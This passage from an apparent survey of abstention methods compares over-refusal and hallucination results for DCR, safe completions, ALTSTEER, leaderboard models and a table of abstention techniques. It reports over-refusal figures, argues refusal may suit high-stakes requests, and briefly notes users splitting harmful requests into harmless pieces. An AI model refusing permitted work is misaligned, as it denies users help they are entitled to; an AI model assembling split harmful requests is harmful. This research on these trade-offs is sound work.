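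The comparison is also an outside test of DCR, which performed poorly. DCR answered more harmless requests than ordinary fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 comparisons and had a lower safety score in all six safety comparisons. However, Chen and colleagues applied DCR to models that had already gone through safety training, while Lu and colleagues designed it to be used before that training. The results therefore suggest that DCR works poorly after safety training, but they don't show how well it works when used as intended.

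### Giving partial help

A system can sometimes give a partial answer instead of a full answer or a refusal. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products produce toxic gas when mixed, the system could say which products to keep apart and what to do after exposure, without giving quantities or instructions for producing the gas.

OpenAI trains models to reply this way with a method it calls safe completions (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). The model first learns to reason about the written safety policy through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal. The reward depends on what the reply contains, so the model does not have to decide whether the user means harm.

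The paper reports that the method made models safer on requests whose answers could be used harmlessly or harmfully, made the remaining safety failures less severe, and substantially increased helpfulness. OpenAI found this in controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3. The controlled experiments are better evidence because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

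One objection to partial help is that a user could ask several narrow questions and combine the individually harmless answers into something harmful. A reward computed separately for each reply would not detect this. Partial help also depends on recognising which details are dangerous, which is harder than refusing the whole subject. For requests where a small mistake could do great damage, a developer may still prefer a refusal.

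*ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the refusal but steers the model to explain it and offer safe alternatives. A user who asks about the toxic gas would learn why the system won't provide instructions for making it and might get advice on safe cleaning.

Over-refusal is harder to measure when replies help only partly. Lu and colleagues search replies for typical refusal phrases and count those without any as answers. This method would count a vague reply as an answer if it avoided those phrases, and might count a useful reply as a refusal if it opened with an apology. A better test would also check whether the user got what they needed.

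Human evaluators in OpenAI's study consistently preferred safe completions to replies from models trained to refuse. Such ratings show which reply people like better, but not what they do after an abstention. A user might rephrase the question, look for the answer elsewhere or stop trusting the system. They might also trust its other answers more because it abstained on this one. To measure these effects, researchers would have to follow people through real tasks, record whether they finished them correctly and count the benefit of avoided errors. The benchmarks described here measure only the model's responses.

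### Current commercial models

AA-Omniscience tests commercial models without any added abstention method. Its index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at 28%, less than a third of GPT-5's.

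The table shows leading models on later leaderboards. Accuracy minus the index gives the share of wrong answers, which is used to calculate the hallucination rate. If a model's accuracy is not among the three highest, the third-highest figure is an upper limit on its accuracy. Rounding could shift the calculated rates by a few points.

| Model | Leaderboard, 2026 | Index | Accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate |
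|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 54 | At most 66% | At most 12% | At most 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 48 | At most 66% | At most 18% | At most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 44 | At most 65% | At most 21% | At most 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 20 | 57% | 37% | 86% |

According to Artificial Analysis, the top index score rose from 33 in April to 54 in October. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but when it can't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one about two-thirds of the time instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers fewer questions correctly but has a higher index score because it makes far fewer mistakes.

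A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model is useful, because a model can achieve one by abstaining whenever a question is difficult. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. In October, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, but Artificial Analysis did not place it among the top three on the index. Its accuracy must therefore be lower than that of all three, since a model with equal accuracy and fewer hallucinations would score higher.

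None of these figures measures how many right answers a model withheld. Measuring that would require prompting the model for its best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did.

### The main methods side by side

The closing table compares systems with and without each method. The first eight rows show the changes in wrong and right answers per 100 questions. The last three rows count decisions to decline or answer, per 100 requests that the model should decline and per 100 that it should answer, regardless of whether the answers were right.

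The tests differ in difficulty and in how often the system abstained, so most rows cannot be ranked against each other. The exceptions are two groups whose methods share a model and a test. One group is semantic entropy and the IDK token, and the other is R-Tuning, TruthRL and KARL. Contrastive decoding is compared with the same kind of decoding without abstention. A dash in the last column means that none of the other studies discussed so far retested the method, though studies not discussed may have.

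| Method | Errors avoided | Useful answers lost | Models and test behind the figures | Tested by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy threshold | 55 | 15 | Mistral-7B, PopQA | Yes, with results from strong to near chance |
| IDK token | 59 | 15 | Mistral-7B, PopQA | A close variant, SEAL, helped one of three models |
| Stopping during reasoning, at 90% abstention | 80 and 56 | 10 and 34 | Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | – |
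| Contrastive decoding with abstention (CDA) | 20 | 10 | Llama-3 8B, Natural Questions | Poor results on some image models, perhaps because of a misprinted formula |
| Second copy checks the answer | 42 and 38 | 12 and 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, illustrated documents | – |
| R-Tuning | 37 | 14 | Llama-3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Yes, with heavy losses of right answers |
| TruthRL | 44 | 4 | Llama-3.1 8B, Natural Questions | Yes, with fewer errors but some runs that collapsed into constant abstention |
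| KARL | 39 | 4 gained | Llama-3.1 8B, Natural Questions | – |
| Refusal token, compared with blocking it | 27 | 11 | Llama-3 8B, XSTest | – |
| Commit–abstain head | 5 | 19 gained | Ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, three datasets | – |
| Rep2Act | 73 | 13 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, VAD-R | – |
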